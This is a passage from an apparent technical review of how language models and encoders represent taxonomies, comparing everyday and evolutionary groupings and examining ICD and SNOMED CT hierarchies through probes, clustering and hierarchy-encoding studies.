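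A better comparison is between the model's representations of crocodiles and lizards in their similarity to its representation of sparrows. Everyday classification groups crocodiles and lizards together as reptiles, but crocodiles are more closely related to sparrows than lizards are. Suppose the cosine similarity between hidden states is 0.70 for crocodile and lizard, 0.45 for crocodile and sparrow, and 0.40 for lizard and sparrow. The crocodile is much closer to the lizard than to the sparrow, but it is also 0.05 closer to the sparrow than the lizard is. Evolutionary classification could explain that difference, while everyday classification could not.

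To rule out other explanations, the researcher would match the crocodile-sparrow and lizard-sparrow pairs on people's similarity ratings and on how often the two words appear together. Co-occurrence could also favor the evolutionary grouping, because popular articles often mention that crocodiles are related to birds.

One branch of the tree can't provide enough evidence. Crocodile, alligator, caiman and gharial paired with 50 birds would give 200 pairs, but some peculiarity of crocodilians could affect all of them. The test therefore needs conflicts from other branches:

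| Item | Everyday partner | Evolutionary partner | What else links the everyday pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| crocodile | lizard | sparrow | scales, reptile houses in zoos |
| coelacanth | tuna | frog | fins, the sea |
| termite | ant | cockroach | colonies, the nickname "white ant" |
| oak | pine | daisy | forests, timber |
| mushroom | lettuce | dog | recipes |

This table should exclude names that contain the everyday group. A lungfish is more closely related to a frog than to a tuna, and a horseshoe crab is more closely related to a spider than to a crab, but the words "fish" and "crab" in their names would bias the test toward the everyday answer. Rare words such as "coelacanth" also need comparison words of similar frequency.

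Dolphins can show how strongly looks and shared contexts affect a model's word vectors. They resemble sharks and live in the same places, but everyday and evolutionary classification now both group them with hippos, as mammals. If the vector for "dolphin" is still closer to "shark" than to "hippo", then looks and contexts outweigh classification in these vectors. In that case, the closeness of "crocodile" and "lizard" would not be evidence that the model uses the category of reptiles.

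The researcher can then vary the context. It has to come before the item, because a word's hidden state in these models reflects only the text up to that word. For example, the word "crocodile" could follow a sentence about comparing genomes or one about a zoo's reptile house. Neither sentence should mention which other animals are grouped with crocodiles.

Tomatoes can be classified in at least three ways. Cooks group them with carrots as vegetables, botanists studying plant structure group them with apples as fruits, and classification by ancestry groups them with tobacco in the nightshade family. For each classification, a researcher could invent a property of tomatoes and ask a language model whether carrots, apples and tobacco share it. The wording should make clear whether the property concerns cooking, plant structure or inheritance.

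After matching, the results for crocodiles could have several meanings:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Crocodiles are no closer to birds than lizards are, in any context | No sign of evolutionary classification in these vectors, though the model may still be able to state it |
| Crocodiles are closer to birds than lizards are, in every context | Evolutionary relationships affect the vectors even when they are irrelevant |
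| Crocodiles are closer to birds than lizards are only after the genome sentence, and the everyday grouping dominates after the zoo sentence | The model stores both classifications, and context selects one |
| Probes find both groupings in every context, but the answers depend on the context | The model stores both, and selection happens after the layer that the probes read |

If the hidden state of "crocodile" is not closer to that of "bird" than to that of "lizard", the researcher should ask the model whether crocodiles are more closely related to birds or to lizards. A wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the evolutionary grouping. If the answer is correct, the model may store the fact in a form that doesn't affect the hidden state of "crocodile" until a prompt asks about ancestry.

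Finding both groupings doesn't prove that the model uses both. To test that, a researcher could edit the hidden state of "tomato" along a direction that separates botanical fruits from other plant parts. If the model uses this direction in botany, the edit should change its answer to a question about plant structure but not its answer to a question about recipes. An edit along a direction for culinary vegetables should do the reverse. If either edit changes both answers equally, the directions may capture general associations with tomatoes rather than two separate classifications.

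## ICD: disease codes with one parent each

Every code in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) has exactly one parent, because the system is mainly meant for counting. The World Health Organization maintains it so that countries can compare causes of death and illness. If a death from tuberculosis counted as both an infection and a lung disease, the chapter totals would add up to more than the number of deaths.

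American hospitals use an extended version, ICD-10-CM, for billing as well as statistics. It has more than 70,000 codes. Its predecessor, ICD-9-CM, went out of use in 2015 but still appears in many research datasets.

### From chapter to code

ICD-10-CM has chapters, which contain blocks, which contain three-character categories. Most categories have further subdivisions. This is the path to one code for diabetic kidney disease:

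| Level | Code or range | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | E00–E89 | Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases |
| Block | E08–E13 | Diabetes mellitus |
| Category | E11 | Type 2 diabetes mellitus |
| Subcategory | E11.2 | Type 2 diabetes mellitus with kidney complications |
| Code | E11.21 | Type 2 diabetes mellitus with diabetic nephropathy |

Exclusion notes settle many borderline cases. The notes at E11 (type 2 diabetes) exclude type 1 diabetes, which is coded at E10, and diabetes that begins in pregnancy, which is coded at O24.4. An "Excludes1" note generally forbids using both codes for the same condition. An "Excludes2" note only means that the other condition isn't part of this one, so a patient who has both gets both codes. Each condition has one place in the hierarchy, but a single patient may have dozens of codes.

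Every case needs a code, including cases nobody anticipated, so the ICD also has residual codes. Coders use an "other specified" code when the doctor has named a condition that has no code of its own, and an "unspecified" code when the record lacks the detail to choose a more specific one. For type 2 diabetes, E11.69 covers any "other specified complication" and E11.8 covers "unspecified complications".

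### How sharp the boundaries are

For a researcher who needs labels, the ICD has an advantage over WordNet because nobody can dispute where it places a code. E11.21, for example, is under E11. But the members of a category may not have much in common medically.

The chapters follow several principles at once. Tumors are grouped by the kind of disease, heart diseases by the organ affected, and complications of pregnancy by the patient's condition. Tuberculosis of the lung counts as an infection, while influenza counts as a respiratory disease.

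*Beyond ICD Codes* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the hierarchy can separate closely related diseases. Mesothelioma of the pleura, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, can cause a build-up of fluid called malignant pleural effusion. Coders are instructed to report the two together, but the ICD puts the mesothelioma in the chapter on tumors and the effusion in the chapter on respiratory diseases. If vectors mainly reflect which terms appear together, as Nava and Wyart argue, the vectors for these two conditions should be close. A test based on distance in the ICD would count that closeness as an error.

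Residual codes are a worse problem, because the diseases under an "other specified" code may share only what they inherit from the parent. Suppose the parent's vector is (2, 0, 0) and four rare diseases under "other" have the vectors (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1). Their average is also (2, 0, 0), so the difference between parent and child is zero and has no direction to test. What the code covers also changes whenever one of these diseases gets its own code.

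Whether a case gets an "unspecified" code depends more on what was recorded than on the disease. Two patients may have the same bacterial pneumonia, but if only one had a laboratory test, the other may be coded as "pneumonia, unspecified organism" (J18.9). Tests of the hierarchy should therefore score residual codes such as this one separately or leave them out.

New editions also move diseases between chapters. ICD-10 moved gout from metabolic to musculoskeletal diseases, and ICD-11 moved stroke from circulatory diseases to diseases of the nervous system. The right answer therefore depends on the edition, as it does with bacterial phyla. ICD-11's underlying database allows a disease to have several parents, although its list for statistics still gives each disease one.

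### Code strings, descriptions and clinical notes

A probe can receive the string "E11.21", its official description, or the notes on a patient with the disease. These inputs test different things.

An ICD code contains an extreme name cue, because its first three characters are its category. The first letter usually gives the chapter too, although D covers both tumors and blood diseases, and H covers both eye and ear diseases.

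Blocks are less visible in the string. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026), which adds the hierarchy to models of health records, warns that shortened codes only approximate the official chapters and blocks. The prefix "E1", for example, covers most diabetes codes but not E08 and E09. It also covers E15 and E16, which belong to a neighboring block on other disorders of blood sugar and the pancreas. Strings are useful for testing whether the model has learned what a code means, for instance whether the hidden state for "E11.21" resembles the one for "diabetic nephropathy".

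Official descriptions also give clues to the hierarchy. "Type 2 diabetes mellitus with kidney complications", for example, repeats the whole title of its parent category. Ordinary disease names make a better test, as common names do for cats, because names like "scurvy" and "rickets" share no words with each other or with "nutritional deficiencies".

Clinical notes come closest to medical practice, but a note may state the diagnosis outright. The label also depends on a coder's judgment, even though the hierarchy is official.

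### Recalling and assigning codes

In early 2024, models could name the ICD chapters but often didn't know individual codes. In *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, Lee and Lindsey (2024) gave eight models the chapters' code ranges, and five models, including GPT-4, named every chapter. The models did worse on single codes, especially in random order. When a list mixed real and fake codes, GPT-4 ignored 36% of the fakes, and the other models ignored none. These results are rough, because one of the paper's sample questions treats A12.01 as a real code, although ICD-10 has no category A12.

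Producing a code from a disease name was harder still. In Kwan (2024), *Large language models are good medical coders, if provided with tools*, GPT-3.5 gave the right ICD-10-CM code for only 6 of 100 conditions. A system that retrieved candidate codes and then ranked them got all 100 right. Ben Shoham and Rappoport found that GPT-4, given solved examples, chose the right description from four options for 73% of ICD-10-CM codes. Recognizing a code therefore seems much easier than recalling one, although the two studies tested different models.

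GPT-5, a newer model, still misdescribed a code in one case from *Foundation Agents Meet Agentic Deep Research* (2026). Asked to predict a patient's future codes, it correctly predicted O34.13, which is for a benign tumor of the uterus in pregnancy, but described it as a code for a uterine scar. Uterine scars belong to the neighboring subcategory, O34.2. GPT-5 apparently associated the code with roughly the right part of the hierarchy but not with its exact meaning, although one case isn't enough to tell how common such errors are.

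Assigning codes to a hospital note requires a model to decide which conditions to report as well as to know their codes. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, tested this on 150 discharge summaries, in which a hospital describes a patient's stay. They grouped codes by how often each occurs in a training set of such summaries: at most 100 times for rare codes and more than 1,000 for common ones. These are the F1 scores for four of the systems:

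| System | Rare | Uncommon | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 from memory | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with reference tools | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in CodeSeeker, a fixed series of steps | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| PLM-ICD, a classifier trained on hospital notes | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

Opus nearly doubled its score on rare codes when it had access to the official index and rules, so it made many of its errors because it had not memorized the code book. Newer models may have memorized more of it. The rarity groups are only a rough guide to what a general model has read, since Jia and colleagues found that how often hospitals use a term is a poor predictor of how often it appears on the web.

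Injuries are also hard to code because the rules require additional codes for the cause and the place where the injury happened. Notes rarely prompt a coder to add the place, so a model can interpret the description of an accident correctly and still omit that code. In a test by Yock and colleagues, three models without tools found only 2% to 3% of the common codes in a set restricted to injuries and their causes.

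Human coders disagree too. In *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (2026), two annotators coded the same 110 notes, and reviewers judged 90% of one annotator's codes and 86% of the other's to be defensible. But on average, only 73% of the codes that either annotator gave a note were given by both. Removing the indefensible codes raised this to just 77%. A model's F1 score therefore partly measures how closely its codes match the habits of the coders who made the answer key.

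Cheng and colleagues suspected that the code strings were an obstacle, so they built new identifiers. They turned each code's profile, which included its description, synonyms and place in the hierarchy, into a vector, then repeatedly clustered the vectors. Codes in the same cluster share the first parts of their identifiers. Four small models trained to produce these identifiers scored 1.3 to 8.0 points higher in F1 than the same models trained to produce ICD codes. The new method also trained the models on the profiles, which may explain part of the gain, but further experiments indicated that grouping codes by meaning mattered.

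The clusters didn't always match the ICD. Acute systolic heart failure (I50.21) clustered more closely with acute diastolic heart failure (I50.31) than with chronic systolic heart failure (I50.22), whereas the ICD puts the two systolic forms together under I50.2. Both groupings are medically reasonable, but each ICD code can have only one parent.

### What clusters of BioBERT vectors reveal

Song, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, looked at how vectors for ICD descriptions group together. They used BioBERT, an older and much smaller language model trained on biomedical papers, and averaged its vectors over the words of each description. They then clustered the codes without using their categories. The clusters were meant to match 18 major categories from the Clinical Classifications Software (CCS), an American grouping of ICD codes that largely resembles the ICD chapters.

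They compared the clusters with the categories using normalized mutual information (NMI). A common version is

NMI = 2 I(K; L) / (H(K) + H(L))

Here I(K; L) is the number of bits of information that a code's cluster K gives about its category L, and H is the uncertainty about K or L alone. NMI is 1 if clusters and categories match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

NMI can be low even when most codes are in the right cluster. Suppose there are four heart diseases and four hormonal ones, and each of two clusters contains three of one kind and one of the other. Six of the eight codes are in the right cluster, but knowing the cluster only reduces the uncertainty about the category from 1 bit to 0.81, so the NMI is 0.19.

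BioBERT's vectors scored 0.39. About half of the codes were in a cluster where their own category was the most common one. One cluster contained 90% of the pregnancy codes, but no cluster contained more than 18% of the skin disease codes. Wording may explain much of this difference, since descriptions of pregnancy codes often mention pregnancy or delivery, while skin diseases have more varied names.

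With the method that Song and colleagues propose, SMI, the score rose to 0.77. SMI doesn't train anything. It adds the vectors of a code's ancestors to the code's own vector:

e(code) = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅

The five terms run from the major category down to the code itself. Every code in a major category therefore contains the same e₁, and codes that are closer in the hierarchy share more terms.

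This would produce a hierarchy even if the vectors were meaningless. Suppose each category and code has a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. Two codes that share four of their five terms then have a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8. Codes that share only the major category have a cosine of 0.2, and codes from different major categories have a cosine of 0. Clusters of the combined vectors would tend to follow the official hierarchy because the researcher used that hierarchy to combine them.

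The rise from 0.39 to 0.77 is therefore not evidence that BioBERT had learned the ICD. SMI may still serve its intended purpose of helping to predict outcomes such as deaths and readmissions from patients' records. But only the 0.39 describes the original model, and it could understate what BioBERT stores, since a linear probe can detect structure too weak for clustering to find.

Song and colleagues also tested, for BioBERT alone, whether a code's vector was closer to its parent's than to those of unrelated concepts. Accuracy was 85% at the coarsest level but only 59% at the finest. It was also lower for rarer codes, which fits the idea that rare terms are harder.

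They also measured the step from each parent to its child, such as from "diabetes mellitus" to "diabetes mellitus with renal manifestations". Steps that added the same kind of detail had an average cosine of 0.66, compared with 0.08 for steps that added different details. BioBERT represents "with renal manifestations" similarly for different diseases. This is a kind of linear structure, but the shared wording could produce it without any knowledge of the hierarchy. The analysis left out "other" and "unspecified" codes, where such regularity is least likely.

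### Training a model on the hierarchy

A related method, described by Li, Li and Song (2026), in *HCOE*, does train on the hierarchy. It maps BioBERT's vectors into hyperbolic space and adjusts the map using sets of three concepts: a child, its parent, and a sibling or unrelated concept. The penalty for each set is

max(0, d(child, parent) − d(child, other) + 5)

where d is distance. If the parent is at distance 3 and the other concept at distance 4, the penalty is 4. It reaches zero only when the parent is closer by at least 5. A second version of the penalty starts from the parent instead of the child. After training, HCOE also combines each code's vector with those of its ancestors.

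The main test asked whether one concept was an ancestor of another, with ten false pairs for every true one. Answering "yes" every time would give an F1 score of about 17. These are the scores for this test and for a second grouping of ICD codes, called PheCodes, that the training didn't use:

| Method | ICD ancestors | PheCode groups |
|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 43.3 | 69.9 |
| HCOE without training on parents and children | 47.6 | 71.5 |
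| HCOE | 75.6 | 80.6 |

Most of the gain came from training on the hierarchy. A map trained to place E11.2 near E11, and E11 near diabetes, will probably also place E11.2 near diabetes, even if that pair was not in its training data. The PheCode result is better evidence of generalization, but PheCodes and the CCS group the same diseases, often in similar ways. Both results reflect what Li and colleagues trained the map to do, so BioBERT's own scores, which were well above chance on the ancestor test, are the relevant measure of what an ordinary model learns from text.

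### A probe of general models

Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, tested eleven Qwen and Gemma models, most of them general-purpose. They collected up to 8,617 discharge summaries and labeled each with the chapter of its main ICD-9 code, one of 17. They averaged each model's hidden states over each summary and trained a linear probe to identify the chapter.

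For ten of the eleven models, the probe's average AUC was between 0.90 and 0.93. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen summary from a chapter scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chapters were therefore easy to identify from the summaries, but the summaries included the section that states the discharge diagnosis. Chapters were also almost as easy to identify in the earliest layers, where hidden states still mostly reflect individual words. A classifier that only counts words might do nearly as well, and would be a good baseline.

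Other tests suggest that the models' vectors contain more than the format of a hospital summary. Directions fitted to the summaries still worked on text from patients' questions, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.82 in the Qwen family. But the results don't carry over well to disease names. Vaidyanathan and colleagues broke the hidden states into simpler features and picked the ten that best identified each chapter. When a Qwen model read only the name of a diagnosis, an average of 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten were active. The researchers take this as a sign that the features respond to a patient's whole situation. A probe trained on summaries may therefore reveal little about how a model represents "gout" on its own.

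In the editing test, the models chose a summary's chapter from a list of 17, and the researchers added the direction for the correct chapter to the hidden state. In Qwen3-8B-Base, this raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.38 to 0.44, and about two thirds of the gain remained after subtracting the effect of random directions. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-27B, the probability rose by only 0.001, indistinguishable from no effect. Again, the layers where the chapters were easiest to read were not the best ones to edit. In Qwen3-8B-Base, edits there changed the answer's probability by only 0.02, compared with up to 0.28 in another layer.

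An error in the list of answers makes this test harder to interpret. From the seventh option on, each chapter's name appears with the code range of the next chapter, so "circulatory" has the codes for respiratory diseases, and no option names injuries. For a model that has learned the ICD, the names and numbers would conflict. The error affects the probe less, because the probe only needs consistent groups.

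A model's answers alone can be misleading. The medically trained II-Medical-8B chose the same letter for about 98% of summaries and was right only 6% of the time, yet its hidden states clearly separated the chapters. Its problem seems to have been giving the answer in the required form.

The study covers only the top level of the ICD, so it doesn't test whether models represent the links between chapters, blocks and categories. A stricter version could remove the diagnosis section and hold out whole blocks. For example, researchers could train a probe to identify the endocrine chapter using patients with thyroid disease or obesity, then test it on patients with diabetes. If the probe failed, the model might still represent diabetes well but have no general category that matches the ICD's chapter.

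## SNOMED CT: clinical terms with several parents

Viral pneumonia is both a viral infection and a lung disease. The ICD gives each code one parent, so it lists viral pneumonia only under respiratory diseases. SNOMED CT can place it under both categories because its concepts may have several parents. This is closer to how doctors think about disease, but many hierarchy tests assume that categories form a tree.

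### Written definitions and inferred parents

According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model*, the terminology consists of concepts, descriptions and relationships. A concept is a single clinical meaning with its own number. For example, viral pneumonia is 75570004. Unlike an ICD code, this number doesn't show the concept's place in the hierarchy. Descriptions are the names people read. Each concept has one unique full name per language and any number of synonyms. Two concepts can share a synonym, so a researcher who gives a model only the synonym may be asking an ambiguous question.

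"Is a" relationships link concepts to their parents, and other relationships describe their attributes. For example, "abscess of heart" has the finding site "heart structure" and the associated morphology "abscess".

Authors write only some of the parent links. SNOMED International's *Stated and Inferred Concept Definitions* explains that a program, often called a reasoner, derives the rest by applying rules of logic to the authors' definitions. For instance, SNOMED CT defines "acute disease" as a disease with a sudden onset or short duration. The reasoner places every disease that fits this description under "acute disease", even if no author has put it there.

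This works only for concepts with complete definitions. SNOMED International calls the others primitive. "Disease" and "drug action" are both primitive, and their definitions state only that each is a clinical finding. If the reasoner treated those definitions as complete, it would infer that the two concepts mean the same thing. It therefore never infers children for a primitive concept, and authors have to add them by hand.

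### Two lines of ancestry

SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Basics* gives viral pneumonia the causative agent "virus" and a finding site in the tissue of the lung. The Dutch entry, Nictiz's *pneumonie door virus (aandoening)*, marks its definition as complete and maps it to a single ICD-10 code, J12.9. In Find-A-Code's *Viral pneumonia 75570004*, a copy of the SNOMED CT entry, two paths lead to the concept:

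| Steps below the root | Path through viral infections | Path through lung diseases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinical finding | Clinical finding |
| 2 | Respiratory finding | Respiratory finding |
| 3 | Lower respiratory tract finding | Lower respiratory tract finding |
| 4 | Lower respiratory tract infection | Lower respiratory tract infection |
| 5 | Viral lower respiratory infection | Infectious disease of lung |
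| 6 | Viral pneumonia | Infective pneumonia |
| 7 | – | Viral pneumonia |

A reasoner could find both parents of viral pneumonia from its attributes. Suppose "viral lower respiratory infection" is defined as an infection of the lower respiratory tract caused by a virus. Viral pneumonia fits because the lungs are part of that tract. It also fits a definition of infective pneumonia as an infection that inflames the lungs.

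The definitions still depend on convention. Doctors often use "pneumonia" and "pneumonitis" interchangeably, but SNOMED International's *Pneumonia vs. Pneumonitis* reserves "pneumonia" for infections, except for some lung diseases that a 2025 international classification calls pneumonias even without an infectious cause. A model trained on ordinary medical text may not follow this rule. Parents also change between editions. SNOMED International's current guide gives the parent of viral pneumonia as "pneumonia" rather than "infective pneumonia".

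The two paths have different lengths, so viral pneumonia has no single depth. This matters for probes that measure depth. *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes to read depth and pairwise distance from the hidden states of large language models. In artificial tasks that involved moving through a tree, the probes found small subspaces that the models needed to perform well. The structure was weaker in mathematical reasoning. To apply such a probe to SNOMED CT, a researcher would first have to choose a rule for depth, such as the length of the shortest path to the root.

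### What several parents do to the geometry

Hierarchical orthogonality can hold for two parents at once. Suppose the vector for infection is (2, 0, 0), viral infection is (2, 1, 0) and pneumonia is (2, 0, 1). If viral pneumonia is (2, 1, 1), the step to it from viral infection is (0, 0, 1) and the step from pneumonia is (0, 1, 0). Each step is at a right angle to the vector of the parent it starts from.

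This works because "viral" and "in the lungs" are perpendicular in the example. Suppose instead that the model's vectors for them overlap, so that pneumonia is (2, 0.6, 0.8). Adding the step from infection to pneumonia to the viral infection vector now gives (2, 1.6, 0.8) for viral pneumonia. The step from viral infection to viral pneumonia is (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its dot product with the viral infection vector is 0.6, so the two are no longer at right angles. If viral pneumonia were (2, 1, 0.5), the step from each parent would be at right angles to that parent's vector, but the step from viral infection to viral pneumonia would differ from the step from infection to pneumonia. With overlapping parents, a model can't have both the right angles and the same step everywhere.

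Having several parents also affects the scoring. If the answer key listed only "viral infection" as the parent of viral pneumonia, the method of Sakata and colleagues would mark "lung disease" as an error. It also allows a stricter editing test. An edit that changes the cause from a virus to a bacterium should turn (2, 1, 1) into (2, −1, 1), which still represents a pneumonia. If the edit also changed the organ, the direction would not represent the cause alone.

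Nava and Wyart's explanation from word co-occurrence assumes a tree too. Take viral and bacterial pneumonia, and viral and bacterial meningitis. Suppose M has the same values for siblings and for more distant terms as in the earlier four-word example. Each disease now has two siblings, one with the same cause and one in the same organ. Apart from the direction that separates nothing, the eigenvalues are

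| What the direction separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| viral from bacterial diseases | 1.953 |
| pneumonia from meningitis | 1.953 |
| viral pneumonia and bacterial meningitis from the other two | 1.649 |

The two main splits have equal eigenvalues, unlike the broad and fine splits of a tree, so any mixture of their directions has the same eigenvalue. A method that extracts the leading directions could therefore return two mixtures, neither of which separates viral from bacterial diseases cleanly, even though the vectors contain both classifications. A labeled probe could still find each classification.

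### Concepts as overlapping regions

A proposal from March 2026 accommodates several parents more naturally. Park and colleagues treat a category as a set of words, but Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, starts from attributes such as "can fly". Each attribute m has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if

v · d ≥ τ

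The points that pass this test form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A concept is the region where the half-spaces of all its attributes overlap. Adding an attribute makes the region smaller, so a child's region lies inside its parent's. For example, viral pneumonia would lie in the overlap of "caused by a virus" and "in the lungs", and the directions for these two attributes need not be perpendicular.

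A lattice is a hierarchy in which any two concepts have one broadest concept below both, called their meet, and one narrowest concept above both, called their join. Xiong proves that vectors with attribute directions and thresholds always produce a lattice. The theorem holds even for random vectors, because any table of which objects have which attributes produces a lattice. It therefore doesn't show that a model's lattice matches a meaningful hierarchy, which has to be tested separately.

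Xiong tested this on WordNet terms for animals, plants, foods, events and cognition, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. Xiong used GPT-4o to list the attributes and label which objects had them. Each object's vector was the model's last hidden state, averaged over the tokens of the object's name and over its synonyms. Xiong found the directions with a form of linear discriminant analysis and set each threshold halfway between the average scores of objects with and without the attribute.

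In Llama, these directions identified the attributes of animals with an F1 score of 82.5%, compared with 63.7% for a simpler method based on averages and 45.3% for random directions. For events, the score was 71.5%. The next test was whether the attributes could predict which concepts belong under which. For each concept A, Xiong computed a profile π_A, which lists how strongly A projects onto every attribute direction, and rescaled it to length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

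Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), φ(x) = log(1 + e^x), and the sums run over all attributes m. The score is high when A has the attributes that are prominent in B. Suppose there are only two attributes, and the profile of viral infection is (1, 0) and that of viral pneumonia is (0.71, 0.71). The score for "viral pneumonia is a viral infection" is 0.67, and the score for the reverse is 0.62. The order is right, but the margin is small. Because no entry in a profile can exceed 1, even a perfect match can't score above 0.73.

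With this score, Llama's F1 for predicting parents was 77.1% for animals and 68.3% for events, compared with 66.7% and 59.1% for the method based on averages. The predicted meets and joins also ranked the correct WordNet concept higher than the baselines did. But some examples look more like lists of similar words than overlaps. The top results for the meet of horse and zebra include "pony" and "stallion", though no animal is both a horse and a zebra.

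SNOMED CT would be a natural next test because it already includes the attributes of its concepts, so GPT-4o would not need to supply them. But its hierarchy is not a lattice. Abeysinghe, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*, found 234,963 places in the September 2021 US edition where two concepts have more than one broadest common descendant. Some of these are signs of missing links. In the March 2020 edition, "neoplasm of abdomen" and "neoplasm of peripheral nerves of trunk" had three such descendants, two of which should have been under the third, "neoplasm of peripheral nerves of abdomen". A model that represented these tumors as a lattice would have correctly disagreed with the official hierarchy.

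### Encoders on SNOMED CT and WordNet

*Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the main direct comparison between SNOMED CT and a hierarchy of everyday words. It uses encoders, small models that turn a name into one vector but do not generate text. The encoder tested on both hierarchies has 33 million parameters, far fewer than the models in most of the earlier tests.

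The study used 364,352 concepts from the December 2023 edition of SNOMED CT and 74,401 nouns from WordNet. In this dataset, SNOMED CT concepts have an average of 1.15 direct parents, compared with 1.02 for WordNet nouns. For every true pair of a child and an ancestor, there are ten false pairs that combine the same child with concepts that are not its ancestors. In one version the false parents are random, and in the other they are mostly the child's siblings. The encoder trained on 90% of the direct links. The test used 5% of the direct links and 5% of the indirect ones, such as the link from viral pneumonia to respiratory finding.

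He and colleagues tested the encoder in three ways. Without any training on the hierarchy, it compared sentences such as "viral pneumonia is a pneumonia" with the same sentence with the parent masked. In the next version, they added a classifier and trained it on the pairs. Their own method, HiT, retrains the encoder to place vectors in hyperbolic space, with children closer to their parents than to other concepts and broad concepts closer to the center. Its score for "A is a kind of B" is

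−(distance between A and B + λ × (B's distance from the center − A's distance from the center))

For example, the WordNet vectors for "personal computer" and "computer" are 5.9 apart, and their distances from the center are 19.1 and 17.5. With λ = 1, "a personal computer is a computer" scores −4.3 and the reverse scores −7.5.

These are the F1 scores:

| Encoder | SNOMED CT, random | WordNet, random | SNOMED CT, siblings | WordNet, siblings |
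|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the hierarchy | 0.297 | 0.209 | 0.213 | 0.188 |
| Trained classifier | 0.888 | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.644 |
| HiT | 0.954 | 0.885 | 0.899 | 0.871 |

Scores are higher for SNOMED CT in every comparison. He et al. attribute this to its more precise names and better organized hierarchy, which would support the view that specialist hierarchies make cleaner tests. But they didn't test this explanation, and the trained versions also had over five times as many training pairs for SNOMED CT (4.16 million compared with 751,000).

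The amount of training data can't explain the untrained encoder's higher score, although that encoder did poorly on both hierarchies. Its results with siblings were barely above the 0.167 that comes from answering yes to every pair. It also scored 0.391 on Schema.org's everyday categories with random false parents, 0.389 on a disease ontology and 0.224 on a food ontology. These scores don't clearly separate specialist hierarchies from everyday ones.

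### Do the names give the parents away?

The name of a SNOMED CT concept often contains the name of a parent, as "viral pneumonia" contains "pneumonia". Full names also end in a tag for their branch, as in "virus (organism)", and concepts in the same branch usually share a tag, so an encoder could have matched the tags. He et al. deleted the tags but kept all other shared words, and they report no baseline that only compares words.

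The scores with sibling pairs suggest that shared words helped. Siblings such as viral and bacterial pneumonia also have words in common, so a shared word is less useful for telling a parent from a sibling than from a random concept. When the false parents were siblings instead of random concepts, SNOMED CT's lead over WordNet fell from 0.088 to 0.025 for the untrained encoder, from 0.261 to 0.099 for the trained classifier and from 0.069 to 0.028 for HiT. This isn't conclusive, since SNOMED CT's siblings may also be closer in meaning than WordNet's.

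Shared words probably can't explain the whole result either. About 87% of the true pairs in the SNOMED CT test are indirect, and distant ancestors have less similar names. Viral pneumonia has seven ancestors below the root in Find-A-Code's copy, and only "viral lower respiratory infection" and "infective pneumonia" share a word with it.

A trained encoder could also do well on distant ancestors partly by learning which concepts are broad. "Clinical finding" is an ancestor of a huge number of concepts, whereas a random concept is usually narrow. The classifiers in the first section used a similar shortcut when they learned that "animal" is usually a parent. This shortcut is available in WordNet too, so it may inflate both scores without explaining the difference between them.

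The false pairs also almost never include a true pair in reverse, so they hardly test whether the encoder can distinguish parent from child. Abeysinghe and colleagues tested this ability in the method on which He and colleagues based their trained classifier, using 100 likely missing links in the NCI Thesaurus, a cancer vocabulary. The method accepted 86 of the links, and it still accepted 69 when the researchers swapped child and parent. It seems to have detected mainly that the two concepts were related.

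Precise names and shared words overlap as explanations, because a more precise medical name is often its parent's name with a word added. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could keep only pairs with no words in common, such as "spondylosis" and "arthritis of spine", and compare them with WordNet pairs that also share no words. The false pairs should include reversed pairs and pairs of equally broad concepts.

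### Finding parents for unfamiliar terms

*Hierarchical Retrieval with Out-Of-Vocabulary Queries* (Dilworth, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies terms that don't match any official name, such as "cold-induced tingling in fingers", which belongs under "paresthesia of finger". Of 54,986 searches that people made in the SNOMED CT browser over five days in December 2025, only 15.1% matched the name of a concept.

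The researchers collected 100 such terms from medical exam and other biomedical questions, and one person chose the correct parent for each. The methods then ranked every concept in SNOMED CT for each term. The table shows how many of the 100 terms had a correct answer ranked first, and the average rank of the direct parent.

| Method | Direct parent first | Parent or ancestor up to four steps higher first | Average rank of direct parent |
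|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching (TF-IDF) | 2 | 2 | 251,820 |
| Word matching (BM25) | 5 | 5 | 101,885 |
| Encoder with no SNOMED CT training | 5 | 5 | 20,127 |
| SapBERT, trained on medical synonyms | 9 | 9 | 26,942 |
| HiT | 9 | 16 | 2,647 |
| OnT | 6 | 6 | 2,179 |

Dilworth's team deliberately chose terms that differ from the official names, and finding one parent among hundreds of thousands of concepts is much harder than judging eleven pairs. Word matching's poor result here therefore doesn't show that shared words were unhelpful to He and colleagues, and HiT's 9 out of 100 doesn't contradict its F1 score of 0.954. HiT's results do show that a model can score well on pairs and still rarely find the exact parent of a new term.

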